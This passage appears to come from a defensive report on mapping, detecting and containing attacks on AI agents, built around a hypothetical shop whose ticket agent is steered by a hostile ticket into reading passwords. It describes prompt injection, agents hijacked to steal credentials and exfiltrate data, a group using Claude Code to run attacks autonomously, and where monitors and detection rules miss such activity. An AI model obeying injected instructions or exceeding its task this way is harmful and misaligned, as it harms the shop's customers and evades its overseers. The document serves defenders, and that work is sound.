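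There is a reasonable case for leaving the protocol out of technique names. Poisoning a tool would work much the same way if the tool connected to the agent by some means other than MCP, and MITRE would have to rename its entries if the industry replaced MCP. But ATT&CK already names sub-techniques after particular technologies, such as the cloud metadata service, because each leaves different traces. An MCP sub-technique would be worth having if defenders could detect MCP attacks in a way that doesn't work for other tools. Arpashree doesn't show that they can, and Akto has a commercial interest in the gap, since it offers its product in the guide as a way to cover it.

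The guide makes the better point that a company needs an inventory of its agents and the tools each can call before it can tell whether it is exposed to data theft through those tools. No public taxonomy can supply that inventory, and any agent missing from it will also be left out when the company matches its systems to attack techniques.

### What the number of techniques says about an attacker

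*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested whether attackers are more dangerous when investigators label their incidents with more techniques. It studied people who had used Anthropic's Claude models for attacks. These attackers directed the models themselves, so the study provides no evidence of how often outsiders hijack other people's agents.

The sample was 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this for such activity, but the researchers selected those with enough detail to classify. They summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

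Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, usually malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Container escape and manipulation of cloud infrastructure were also rare.

These low figures may understate how often the attackers moved between systems, because the researchers could see only what people asked Claude to do. Someone who had Claude write malware and then explored the victim's network by hand would count towards malware development but not lateral movement.

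To measure risk, the researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added these parts instead of multiplying them. In a multiplied score, a beginner who accidentally produced a working self-spreading program would get zero for intent and therefore zero overall, even though the program might be dangerous. The drawback of adding is that the score does not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

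The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to this score. The correlation was 0.27, so technique count explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, Guru and colleagues' name for the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

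GTG-1002 stood out for the software it built around the model. The group connected Claude Code to hacking tools so that the model could carry out the stages of an attack one after another and choose what to do next. An ATT&CK table would list those stages but not who or what linked them.

Lateral movement was a better indicator. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This result may be partly circular, because the researchers say lateral movement is among the activities given the highest risk weight in their scoring. They tested for a similar problem with technical sophistication and found that removing it from the score hardly changed the ranking, but they do not report doing the same for lateral movement.

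The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to growing use of Claude for work inside a victim's network, such as listing user accounts, which suggests that better detection does not fully explain the rise.

Some of the counts are already hard to compare with newer ones. For example, 84.4% of the accounts used at least one technique under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE split in two in version 19, about a month after the study period ended. MITRE has published guidance on moving to the new tactics, but updating the figure would require reassigning each old observation individually.

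### Should autonomy have its own technique?

All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that ATT&CK is complete, because the researchers looked for techniques and did not record other behaviour as observations. They found the missing behaviour when they examined the most dangerous accounts in detail. ATT&CK had no technique number for a model that runs a whole attack, picks its targets or decides when to change direction. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics.

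Anthropic was discussing this gap with MITRE in June 2026. In October, MITRE released version 20 with new AI-related techniques, which may have closed part of it. Shared labels for autonomy would let defenders compare cases like GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face intrusion, where the attack's speed and the number of agents mattered as much as any individual step.

Victims usually can't see whether an attack is autonomous. A company can see a request for a secret in its logs, but it has to infer whether a person or a model chose to make it. Anthropic could read what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do, but Sysdig, in its marimo case, could only infer that no human was directing the intruder. If MITRE gave autonomy a technique number, it would list an uncertain judgement alongside events that anyone can check.

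A record of how the steps connect would be easier to verify. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a format for this called Attack Flow. According to the Center's *Blog Posts*, the fourth version of Attack Flow helps defenders turn evidence from an incident into connected flows. For the shop, a flow could show that the ticket led to the tool call, that the tool call returned a token, and that the token opened the payment service. A list of techniques contains the same steps but doesn't show which ones depended on which. Knowing this is valuable because blocking a step that everything else depends on may stop the whole attack.

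### Would two analysts choose the same labels?

Comparisons between incidents are reliable only if different analysts classify the same evidence in roughly the same way. That is doubtful, because the hostile ticket, the stolen password and the malicious Hugging Face dataset each fit more than one label.

Guru and colleagues do not report how often a second analyst, given the same account summaries, would have chosen the same techniques. The large patterns would probably hold despite some disagreement, since 69% and 6.5% are far apart. Smaller changes are less certain. For example, a slight change in how people applied the account discovery label could produce a difference the size of the 8.9% rise that the researchers report between the two halves of the study.

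A fairly simple test would have several analysts classify the same incident reports independently, then measure how often they agree beyond chance. Suppose two analysts agree on 80% of their decisions but would have agreed on 60% by chance. They have achieved 20 of the 40 percentage points available beyond chance, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. That would be enough to compare broad trends, but not to conclude much from one extra technique in a report.

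### Adding likelihood and impact

None of the labels for the stolen password shows whether the shop should worry about it more than its other problems. The password might open a test database or the payment service. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the OWASP lists and guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, mainly describe which kinds of problem exist, and that companies still lack a systematic way to apply these resources to a particular system.

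Their method works backwards from harms to the attacks that could cause them. The assessor first draws a diagram of the system that shows where data moves and where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. The owner then rates how bad it would be if someone disclosed each asset, altered it or blocked access to it. For every serious outcome, the assessor builds an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the outcome into the objectives an attacker must achieve and the possible ways to achieve each. At this stage, the assessor consults catalogues such as ATLAS and OWASP's lists for techniques to consider.

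The assessor next rates each route as low, moderate or high in likelihood, depending on the skill it requires and the defences in place. The ratings combine by a simple rule. An attacker needs only one route to each objective, so the objective takes the rating of its easiest route. The attacker must achieve every objective, so the whole outcome takes the rating of its hardest objective. In short:

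*likelihood of the outcome = the minimum, over all objectives, of the maximum likelihood among that objective's routes*

Risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact.

An attacker who wants the shop's payment password has to steer the model, read the password and get it out. All three objectives are currently likely, so the outcome is too. If the shop narrowed the agent's role so that it couldn't read the password, the likelihood of the second objective would drop to low, and so would the likelihood of the whole outcome, although the model would be as easy to deceive as before. Relabelling the incident wouldn't lower the likelihood, because it depends on the shop's permissions.

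Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate the method on a modelled OpenClaw installation, in which a developer's agent answers customer emails and a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' records. They rate the risk as very high, at 9. Putting the agent's command tool in a container without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send messages from outside the container. The score falls to 3 only when they also restrict who can receive email and clean the agent's replies.

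The tree shows that the container closed one route to data theft and left others just as easy. A technique list would have shown this less clearly, because someone matching defences to techniques might have marked data theft as covered once the container was in place.

The method also covers accidents. In another scenario, the developer makes a routine request and the model produces a faulty database command that changes customers' bookings. There is no attacker's skill to rate, so the assessor estimates how likely the mistake is. This avoids the difficulty MITRE's catalogues have with harm that no outside adversary intended.

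The scores are less exact than they look because they come from expert judgement on three-point scales. Two assessors could disagree about them, just as two analysts could about techniques. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using results from attack tests or operating records to improve the ratings.

The rule for combining them can also underestimate or overestimate risk. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to extract a password, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 66%, but the rule would give 30%. If the attacker instead needs to achieve two objectives, each with an independent 50% chance, the chance of achieving both is 25%, but the rule would give 50%. The researchers acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and they recommend looking at the full set of routes alongside the easiest one.

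So far they have applied the method only to a single agent, and they expect that attacks spreading between agents may require extending it. The shop already has this problem, because separate trees for its ticket agent and its refund agent could both look safe unless the assessor noticed that an attack can spread from one to the other through a false note in a closed ticket.

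## How can defenders detect a compromised agent?

Suppose an attacker has steered the online shop's ticket agent into reading a stored password. The request came from the right service account, through an approved tool, and the API server allowed it. It might still have looked suspicious if it had come from an ordinary program such as the checkout service, which sends the same few requests all day. But the ticket agent chooses its requests to suit each ticket, and even a harmless ticket about a rare fault can lead it to do something it has never done before.

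A defender therefore has to work out whether an action made sense for the ticket, as well as whether the agent had permission for it. Hirschberg (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection*, argues that ATLAS is not a plan for doing this, because it sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, while a security team has to decide where to look. The team can't usefully answer "Do we detect prompt injection?" until it identifies the log that would contain the evidence.

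Hirschberg is right about this, although his company, ARMO, sells the kind of monitoring he recommends. His ATLAS technique numbers also need checking. For example, he lists indirect prompt injection as AML.T0054, which is the number for LLM Jailbreak.

Monitoring a running agent can't reveal every problem. If someone poisons a model's training data, the evidence dates from before the agent ran. An excessive permission is a setting, so a configuration review can find it before anyone misuses it.

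### Four sources of evidence

The table below lists the discovery and lateral movement techniques, and some closely related ones, that each source can reveal. T1613 has the same name and number in version 20 of ATT&CK. The other ATT&CK names predate that version, and the ATLAS names come from version 2026.07.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent traces | An attacker asking about the agent's tools (AML.T0084.001); tool calls that act on another system (AML.T0053) | A stolen token in use on another computer (AML.T0091.000) |
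| Container runtime events | Searches for AI software on the machine (AML.T0089); Escape to Host (T1611) | Questions to the agent about its tools; the content of its requests to the cluster |
| Kubernetes audit logs | Container and Resource Discovery (T1613); reading secrets (T1552.007); running commands in other pods (T1609) | Escapes through a kernel flaw; the use of cloud roles |
| Cloud control-plane logs | Cloud Infrastructure Discovery (T1580); taking on another role (T1548.005) | Events inside a container or cluster |

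#### Agent traces

A trace is the record that the program around the model keeps of each task. It can include the text the model received, the tools it called, their results and any approval a person gave. Of the four sources, only the trace contains the hostile ticket. A defender could also use the trace to see the ticket agent giving another agent a false order.

The trace covers only what passes through that program. If an attacker copies the agent's token and uses it elsewhere, the trace won't record what the attacker does after the theft. An attacker who can run code in the agent's container might also alter the trace, so the shop should send each entry to a separate system immediately. That system needs strong protection because it will hold customers' messages and any password the agent has read.

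Few companies could read every trace by hand. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses and logs the policy violations and malicious content it detects, according to Google Cloud's *View security and audit findings*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes another service, which analyses logs and traces separately from the agent's work to avoid slowing it down. As a result, an alert may arrive after the agent has leaked a password.

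According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, the anomaly service combines statistical models with a language model acting as a judge. The judge could flag an agent that reads passwords when its task is to handle a complaint about a checkout page, a mismatch that would be hard to define in a fixed rule. But the judge may have to read text the attacker wrote, which could try to inject instructions into it too.

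Poisoned memory is harder to find. Hirschberg notes that it may cause only a gradual change over many sessions, with no single event that looks wrong.

#### Container runtime events

Monitoring software can record which programs start in a container, which files they open and where they connect. These events are usually the best evidence of an escape to the host. For Linux, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) treats a new host process as a sign of escape if it starts soon after a container makes odd system calls, for example within 60 seconds. Datadog's *Container escape attack* also combines signs, such as a container starting in privileged mode and a program reading files that describe the container's environment.

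Runtime events can reveal discovery that involves no request to the API server. MITRE's *Container and Resource Discovery* (2021) gives the example of CanisterWorm, malware that checks whether it is running in a Kubernetes pod by looking for the local service account folder.

Monitoring software reveals less about requests to the cluster. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* notes that a program can control Kubernetes through a code library inside the program. If the ticket agent's tool works this way, it reads a password without starting a new process. The monitoring software records an encrypted connection to the API server, which looks much like the connection for a restart.

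Some rules are also written for human intruders. Elastic's *Kubelet Pod Discovery Detected via Defend for Containers* triggers only on interactive processes, which usually means someone is typing at a command line. An agent's tools often run commands without an interactive session, so the rule could miss pod discovery by an agent.

#### Kubernetes audit logs

The API server can log each request with the account that made it, the resource involved and whether the server allowed it. An administrator's audit policy determines how much of this the server records.

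MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Container and Resource Discovery* (2025) suggests setting a limit based on how many requests for pods and nodes a user normally makes. Elastic's *Kubernetes Multi-Resource Discovery* is a working rule for the same technique. It groups requests by account, network address and client program, and raises a medium-severity alert if a group covers three or more kinds of resource in a one-minute window. The copy in Detection.FYI's *Kubernetes Multi-Resource Discovery* excludes a security scanner's account, presumably because a scanner lists resources constantly.

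A limit of three kinds of resource is reasonable for a whole cluster, but the shop could set a stricter limit for a single agent. The ticket agent doesn't need to look up access roles, so even one request for them would be worth investigating.

The audit log can also show someone creating a pod with access to the host's files, or running commands in another pod. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Container Administration Command Abuse* (2025) recommends checking whether such commands come from the usual accounts, addresses and namespaces. The log may omit commands sent directly to a node's kubelet, the program that runs its pods, because they can bypass the API server.

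None of these entries records why the agent made a request. In a sample event in NCC Group's *Detection Engineering for Kubernetes Clusters*, the authorisation decision is "allow" and the reason field is empty. When Kubernetes fills in that field, it normally names the access rule that permitted the request, which would not help an analyst tell an injected ticket from a routine one.

#### Cloud control-plane logs

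The cloud provider's audit log is the main source of evidence for role chains, new access keys and attempts to survey an account's contents. Elastic recommends an alert for the first time a user or role looks up its own identity in AWS, a common first step for someone with an unfamiliar key. It also has a rule that detects one access token being used from several network addresses. The intruder in the November 2025 AWS case changed address with each request, so such a rule might well have caught them.

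An attacker who acts through the agent's own tools would be harder to spot, because the requests come from the usual address with the usual credentials. Other changes may still stand out. Google Cloud can report a finding when a dormant service account becomes active in an AI service, or when an account uses an AI method that is new to it.

When a program collects its role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, the request stays on the machine, so the management log normally doesn't record it. A defender may not see the theft until someone uses the credentials. The default log on AWS also may not show which files the attacker took, because a company has to turn on logging for reads of individual stored files.

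### How a session identifier connects the logs

An analyst who sees a suspicious password request in the API server's log needs to find the ticket that led to it. Matching the two by time is unreliable because the agent may be working on several tickets at once. If the request and the ticket are logged with the same session identifier, the analyst can match them directly.

The program around the model creates a random identifier when it opens a ticket and writes that identifier beside every input and tool call in the trace. The tool then includes the identifier in its request. In Kubernetes, the identifier can go in the field that names the client program, which the audit log can record. On AWS, it can often go in the session name, which a program can choose when it takes on a role, as the intruder who used "claude-session" apparently did. The analyst can then search all the logs for one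 identifier and follow the attack from the ticket to the tool call, the password request and the reply.

The surrounding program should add the identifier without involving the model, since an injected instruction could make the model change it. Even then, the identifier does not prove where a request came from, because someone with a stolen token could put any value in that field.

The shop can still use the identifier to look for stolen tokens. Every request from the agent's service account should correspond to a tool call in the trace. A request with no matching tool call is worth an alert, because either the tracing has failed or someone is using the account outside the agent.

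An analyst can use the identifier to find which text the model had received, but not which sentence caused the action. The identifier also covers only one session. In the false refund example, the refund agent's session would lead an analyst to the note but not to the hostile ticket that caused it. To make the ticket traceable, the shop would need to store with each note the identifier of the session that produced it.

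### Turning a technique into a detection

ATT&CK's detection strategies are a useful model for writing detections. MITRE introduced them alongside analytics to replace its older detection notes. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) describes a strategy as a high-level approach and an analytic as the detection logic for a particular platform. An analytic lists the required logs and the "mutable elements", which are settings that each company has to choose. MITRE counts 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for Enterprise systems in version 20.

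MITRE's *Detect Abuse of Container APIs for Credential Access* (2025) covers the theft of passwords through a cluster's API (T1552.007). It links unusual API requests to access to logs, secrets or service accounts. The shop could adapt it to the ticket agent as follows.

A hijacked agent would probably use its cluster tool to list the secrets in its namespace or read one of them. A month of logs might show that the agent normally reads only one secret, its own login for the ticket system.

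To detect the theft, the shop needs the API server's audit log and the agent's trace, linked by session identifiers. The audit policy should record who requested which secret but leave out the server's response, which would copy the passwords into the log.

The rule raises an alert if the ticket agent's account lists secrets or reads any secret except its own login. The alert should include the ticket from the matching session. If no session matches, the alert should have a higher priority, because someone may have stolen the token.

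The shop has to choose MITRE's settings carefully. One setting excludes administrators and deployment pipelines that read secrets legitimately. If the shop added the agent to that list to reduce false alarms, the rule would miss every theft through the agent. Another setting filters requests by network address, which can help find a stolen token but not a steered agent, because the agent sends its requests from its usual pod. MITRE also looks for a command run in a pod followed by the retrieval of a secret. The ticket agent can retrieve a secret without running a command first, so the shop's rule should not depend on that step.

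False alarms would mostly come from changes in the agent's work. An engineer might ask it to investigate a failing database login, or a new version of the agent might need another password. Helm, a common package manager for Kubernetes, normally keeps its release records in secrets, so an agent that checks a program's installed version could also trigger the rule.

The shop can test the rule by putting a fake password in a copy of the cluster and submitting a ticket that openly asks the agent to read it. The team should check whether the alert arrives, how long it takes and whether it includes the right ticket. If the model refuses, the rule hasn't been tested, so the team should also request the password directly under the agent's account. The team can estimate the false alarms by running the rule on a month of old logs. It should repeat these tests whenever it changes the agent or the audit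 policy.

### Elastic's case for watching outcomes

A process tree shows which program started which. A coding agent may start compilers, package installers and command shells all day, and rules written for ordinary programs can produce many false alarms about them. Defenders can reduce these alarms by trusting the agent and everything it starts.

Elastic argues against suppressing all alerts for activity under an approved parent process, because malicious commands can run under the same parent as legitimate ones. It recommends suppressing only noisy routine activity, such as repeated package installations on a build machine. Even if the parent is an approved agent, alerts should stay on for outcomes such as a program collecting credentials, someone using those credentials, or a new or AI-related program contacting an unusual destination. Elastic also includes a data-processing or web service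 starting a command line. That alert makes sense for a service that rarely does so, but it would be a poor one for a coding agent.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* rule applies the argument to AI tools that open credential files, login keys or browser data. Another rule picks out existing security alerts if an AI tool appears anywhere in the process's ancestry, so Elastic still uses the process tree, but as a reason to look more closely at an alert.

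This approach depends on what counts as unusual. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* treats a long list of domains as familiar, including GitHub and Hugging Face. Mandiant's testers had an assistant upload private code to the testers' own GitHub account, and OpenAI's agents passed commands through Hugging Face datasets. Neither destination would have counted as unusual under this rule. A defender would need to know which account received the data, which the domain name alone doesn't show.

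Elastic and Hirschberg also differ on how much to rely on sequences of events. Elastic finds sequences useful but considers them easier to evade than a single lasting outcome. Hirschberg argues that evidence from one place is not enough, since an attack may begin in the agent's input and become visible only in a tool or an identity. For the shop, it seems sensible to alert on the password request alone and use the sequence to investigate. If the rule also required a suspicious ticket, an injection with innocent wording could avoid triggering it.

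Hugging Face's responders noticed oddities such as repeated actions, which Elastic recommends using as context and not as grounds for blocking. These oddities would be even less useful for finding a hijacked agent, because the shop's own agent may repeat steps and make odd mistakes during normal work.

### Google's findings for managed agents

On a managed service, the customer may have no access to the machine that runs the agent, so the provider has to supply much of the evidence. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors for agents on Agent Runtime, which is still called Agent Engine in the detector names. Some monitor the agent's container for malicious programs, unexpected command lines and escape attempts. Others analyse audit logs and the agent's output. Google labels all of them previews.

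| What Google detects | Source | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| An agent scans for open ports | Agent logs | Low |
| An agent fetches a service account token from the metadata service | Agent logs | Low |
| An agent's identity looks up its own permissions | Identity audit logs | Low if authorised, high if not |
| An agent's identity repeatedly fails to make changes | Administrative audit logs | Medium |
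| An agent gets an access token across projects | Identity audit logs | Low |
| An agent copies BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation | BigQuery audit logs | High |

Most of the discovery findings are low-severity, which is understandable because agents do some of the flagged activity legitimately. However, XM Cyber's attack on Agent Engine began by fetching a token from the metadata service. A team that reviewed only high-severity findings could miss that step and not notice the attack until data started to leave.

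Even then, a finding's default severity might be too low to attract attention. Google rates an agent's export of a Cloud SQL database to an outside storage bucket as high severity, but it rates the extraction of BigQuery data to an outside bucket as low. The harm could be the same, so customers should set their own priorities for these findings.

The container detectors work best against recognisable attack tools. Google Cloud raises a container escape finding when a process runs a known suspicious program, and links the finding to ATT&CK's Escape to Host technique. Google also uses machine learning to analyse Bash and Python scripts, which could reveal malicious code that nobody has catalogued. Neither method would help much if the ticket agent read a password through its approved tool.

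The monitoring process can take up to a minute to start, so it might miss an agent that finishes quickly. Also, if the service finds no incident, it keeps none of the information it collected. That is good for privacy, but investigators who learn of an attack a month later will need other logs.

### What has anyone tested?

Elastic and Google don't give detection or false alarm rates for these detections, and neither cites an independent test of them against hijacked agents. Elastic replayed the Hugging Face intrusion using public information and mock data to show how its software groups alerts, and says it does not claim complete coverage. Google Cloud's *Test Agent Platform Threat Detection* has customers run a demonstration agent designed to trigger the detectors. This confirms that the service is on, but the customer already knows the activity is malicious.

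Other vendors' tests have similar limits. Splunk's *Cisco Isovalent*, a rule for escapes to the host, comes with sample data that anyone can replay. It passes its unit and integration tests, but these don't show how often the rule goes off in a busy cluster. Wazuh ran several Kubernetes attacks from Stratus Red Team, a set of attack simulations, and used audit logs to detect them. The attacks include relevant techniques such as listing secrets, but they don't involve an agent acting on a hostile ticket.

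The closest thing to outside scrutiny of vendors' coverage claims is a Center for Threat-Informed Defense study of 144 published detection rules that use Windows security logs. The Center found that the rules' ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or good the coverage is. The same caution should apply to a vendor's table of ticked ATLAS techniques.

Hugging Face's monitoring found a real intrusion by AI agents, which is encouraging. But one success does not establish a detection rate, and those agents had broken in from outside. A better test, run by someone other than the vendor, would mix hijacked sessions with ordinary ones and report false alarms as well as detections.

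### Why most alerts can be false

The false alarm rate matters so much because hijacked sessions are probably rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ticket agent handles 10,000 sessions, an attacker hijacks one, and an alert based on the trace goes off in 95% of hijacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones.

The shop can expect about 100 false alerts, which is 1% of 9,999. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is:

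*precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%*

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 17 hours to check them all. More than 99% of the alerts are false alarms, even though the detector sounds accurate.

Now suppose the shop adds an alert for unusual network destinations. It goes off in 90% of hijacked sessions and also in 1% of harmless ones. The shop investigates only the sessions that trigger both alerts. If the two are independent, a harmless session triggers both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A hijacked session triggers both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The precision is then:

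*precision = 0.855 / (0.855 + 1.00) ≈ 46%*

Nearly half of the investigations would now involve a real attack, but the chance of missing the hijacked session would rise from 5% to 14.5%.

Real alerts are rarely independent, because the same harmless event can trigger several of them. A serious outage may lead the agent to call unfamiliar tools and contact new addresses in the same session. A new version of the agent can do the same in every session until someone updates the rules. Two alerts may also record the same action, as when the agent requests a password once and both the trace and the API server's log produce an alert.

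If the network alert goes off in 20% rather than 1% of the harmless sessions that have already triggered the trace alert, the combination produces about 20 false alerts, and precision falls to about 4%.

| | Trace alert only | Both alerts, if independent | Both alerts, with shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the hijacked session | 95% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Expected false alerts | 100 | 1 | 20 |
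| Precision | 0.9% | 46% | 4% |

The last column keeps the 85.5% chance of detection for simplicity, but the alerts can fail together. An attacker who uses only the agent's approved tools and the ticket system might trigger neither alert.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If attackers hijacked 100 of the 10,000 sessions, the trace alert alone would have a precision of about 49%. A vendor who tests a product on equal numbers of hijacked and harmless sessions will therefore report a much higher precision than the shop would see.

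The shop can estimate the overlap by running both alerts on old sessions it believes were harmless. If both go off in 20 of 10,000 sessions instead of about one, they share a cause, and the team should look for that cause before relying on the combination.

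## How can defenders limit what a compromised agent reaches?

The online shop can't guarantee that its ticket agent will never follow a hostile ticket, and an alert may arrive after the damage, but the shop can limit in advance what an attacker would gain from a successful injection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) takes this approach in a design for running agents on Kubernetes. The design assumes that after an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses all the agent's later tool calls and their arguments, and none of its guarantees depends on better models or input filters.

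The assumption is pessimistic, since a real model might refuse some of the attacker's requests. But it lets the shop work out the possible damage from its own permissions, without predicting how the model will behave.

### Counting what an agent can reach

To work out what a compromised agent can reach, a defender can draw a graph whose points are identities, credentials and resources such as databases. An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can read, change or use the second. The reachable set is every point the arrows lead to, starting from the agent.

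Suppose the shop's deployment agent can read 40 secrets. Three of them give access to separate groups of 25, 60 and 10 resources. The other 37 give access to nothing further.

*reachable set = 40 + 25 + 60 + 10 = 135*

If the shop limits the agent to two secrets that open nothing further, the agent reaches two.

The number of secrets an agent can access is a poor guide to the danger. If the shop removed the 37 harmless secrets, the agent could still reach 98 points, whereas removing only the other three would leave it 37. An administrator with time for a single change should remove the agent's access to the secret that opens 60 resources, which would leave 74 points within reach.

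That calculation holds only if the agent has no other route to those resources. If its cloud role also gave it access to the same 60 resources, removing the secret would shrink the set it can reach by only one.

Microsoft gives similar advice about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to carry out penetration tests (authorised mock attacks). Criminals and state groups have adopted the program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, Microsoft recommends listing internet-facing systems and first fixing those that lead to sensitive data or higher privileges.

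The count weights all resources equally, but the group of 60 might be test databases and the group of 10 might be customers' payment records. The graph also omits attacks that spread through text. The refund agent might act on a false note from the ticket agent, even though no credential connects them. To include this risk, the shop can take everything an agent can write and draw an arrow from it to every agent that reads it.

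### Which path each measure removes

Each measure below removes a different kind of arrow. The mitigations come from version 2026.07 of ATLAS, and some are only approximate matches.

| Measure | Path it removes | Closest ATLAS mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| One identity per agent | From one agent to permissions that only another agent needs | Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0026) |
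| Short-lived, narrow credentials | From an old stolen credential to the resources it once opened | AML.M0026, which covers narrow permissions but not expiry |
| The requesting user's authority | From a user with few permissions to the agent's broader ones | Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0027) |
| Stronger container isolation | From the agent's container to its node | Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) |
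| Outbound network limits | From the agent to an attacker's server | AML.M0032 |
| Admission policy | From permission to change something to a dangerous change | AML.M0026, which includes rules based on a request's attributes |
| Tool gateway | From an approved tool to harmful uses of it | AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028); Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) |
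| Human approval | From a hijacked agent to a consequential action that nobody has reviewed | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029) |

#### Identities and credentials

If two agents share a service account, an attacker who hijacks either one gets the permissions of both. Podala Narasimha gives each agent, and each class of tool server, its own account. Pods that never call the Kubernetes API get no token. An agent's roles apply to one namespace and are read-only by default. They exclude permissions such as reading secrets, running commands in pods, creating service account tokens and changing access roles, which an attacker could use to gain further permissions.

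The main drawback of giving each agent a separate identity is the administrative work of maintaining an account and a role for each one. The platform team should control the link between each service account and its cloud role. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own namespace might give itself a more powerful cloud role. Separate identities don't prevent an attacker from misusing the permissions an agent needs.

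InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes running each agent task as a separate Kubernetes Job, a workload that stops when its task is finished. The task gets narrow, short-lived credentials from Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets. But every agent then depends on Vault, so a Vault outage could stop them all.

Credential expiry is better at ending prolonged abuse than at stopping fast attacks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports a Microsoft case in which an attacker's agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. A credential that lasted an hour would not have expired in time. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a longer attack, investigated by Google, in which a botnet used leaked credentials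 to make millions of language-model requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked them.

A better option is to keep credentials away from the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, tool servers hold the passwords, use them on the agent's behalf and never return them. The shop's ticket tool could log in to the ticket system this way, and the agent's account would then need no secrets. The tool server would still need protection, because an attacker who broke into it could steal the password.

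#### The requesting user's authority

Defenders can limit an agent that works for employees to what the requesting employee may do. In the October design, a gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. A tool then performs an action only if both have permission. If a junior engineer asks the agent to delete a database that only senior staff may delete, the tool rejects the request.

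Every tool must support these combined tokens, and Podala Narasimha notes that there is no standard way to pass a user's identity through a chain of agents. In Kubernetes, the design uses impersonation, and a rule lists whom the agent may impersonate. That list is essential because an agent that can impersonate anyone could act as an administrator.

Like the rule that David C passed on, this measure would leave the ticket agent unable to restart anything for a customer. When an employee uses the agent, it can have too much access. If an administrator asks it to summarise the day's tickets and an attacker wrote one of them, the agent reads the attacker's text with the administrator's permissions. The measure stops users from using the agent to exceed their own permissions, but an attacker could still misuse those permissions through the agent.

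#### Container isolation

Two widely used programs add a layer between a container and its node's shared kernel. gVisor handles a container's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and Kata Containers puts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker would also have to defeat this extra layer.

gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. Availability also varies by provider. Podala Narasimha reports that Google offers a managed sandbox based on gVisor that can be ready in under a second, while Microsoft offers one based on Kata for certain nodes. Amazon has no managed equivalent, so its customers must install and patch the software themselves. MITRE also recommends building each sandbox from a clean image before every run, which prevents files left by one task from affecting the next.

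Defenders can look up which cloud products address Escape to Host (T1611), but they need to verify the listings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1611 Escape to Host Mappings*, based on version 16.1 of ATT&CK, rates an AWS configuration check as only partial coverage because attackers may find other ways out. The check applies to Amazon's own container service, not to Kubernetes. For Google Cloud, the Center recommends a type of pod policy that Kubernetes removed in 2022, so administrators should use its successor, the Pod Security Standards.

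Isolation is most valuable for agents that write and run code. It would do little for the ticket agent, whose main risk comes from its service account.

#### Outbound connections

Podala Narasimha's network rules block all outbound connections from an agent except those to the gateway, the language model's address, and DNS, which looks up internet names. The rules have to use names because the numerical addresses behind a service change. Standard Kubernetes network rules don't support names, so the shop would need an extension or a proxy. On Microsoft's service, the extension costs extra and may slow traffic above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Strict rules also break agents that need to look up documentation online.

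An attacker can still send data through a permitted destination, as Mandiant's testers did with GitHub. The model's provider also receives everything in the model's input. Podala Narasimha's sample rule permits DNS lookups of any name. Attackers can hide small amounts of data in these lookups, so the shop should limit lookups to the names its agent needs.

Podala Narasimha draws on an idea from Willison and Meta that serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The ticket agent has to read and answer strangers' messages, so the shop gains most by removing the agent's access to the passwords.

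#### Checks on each request

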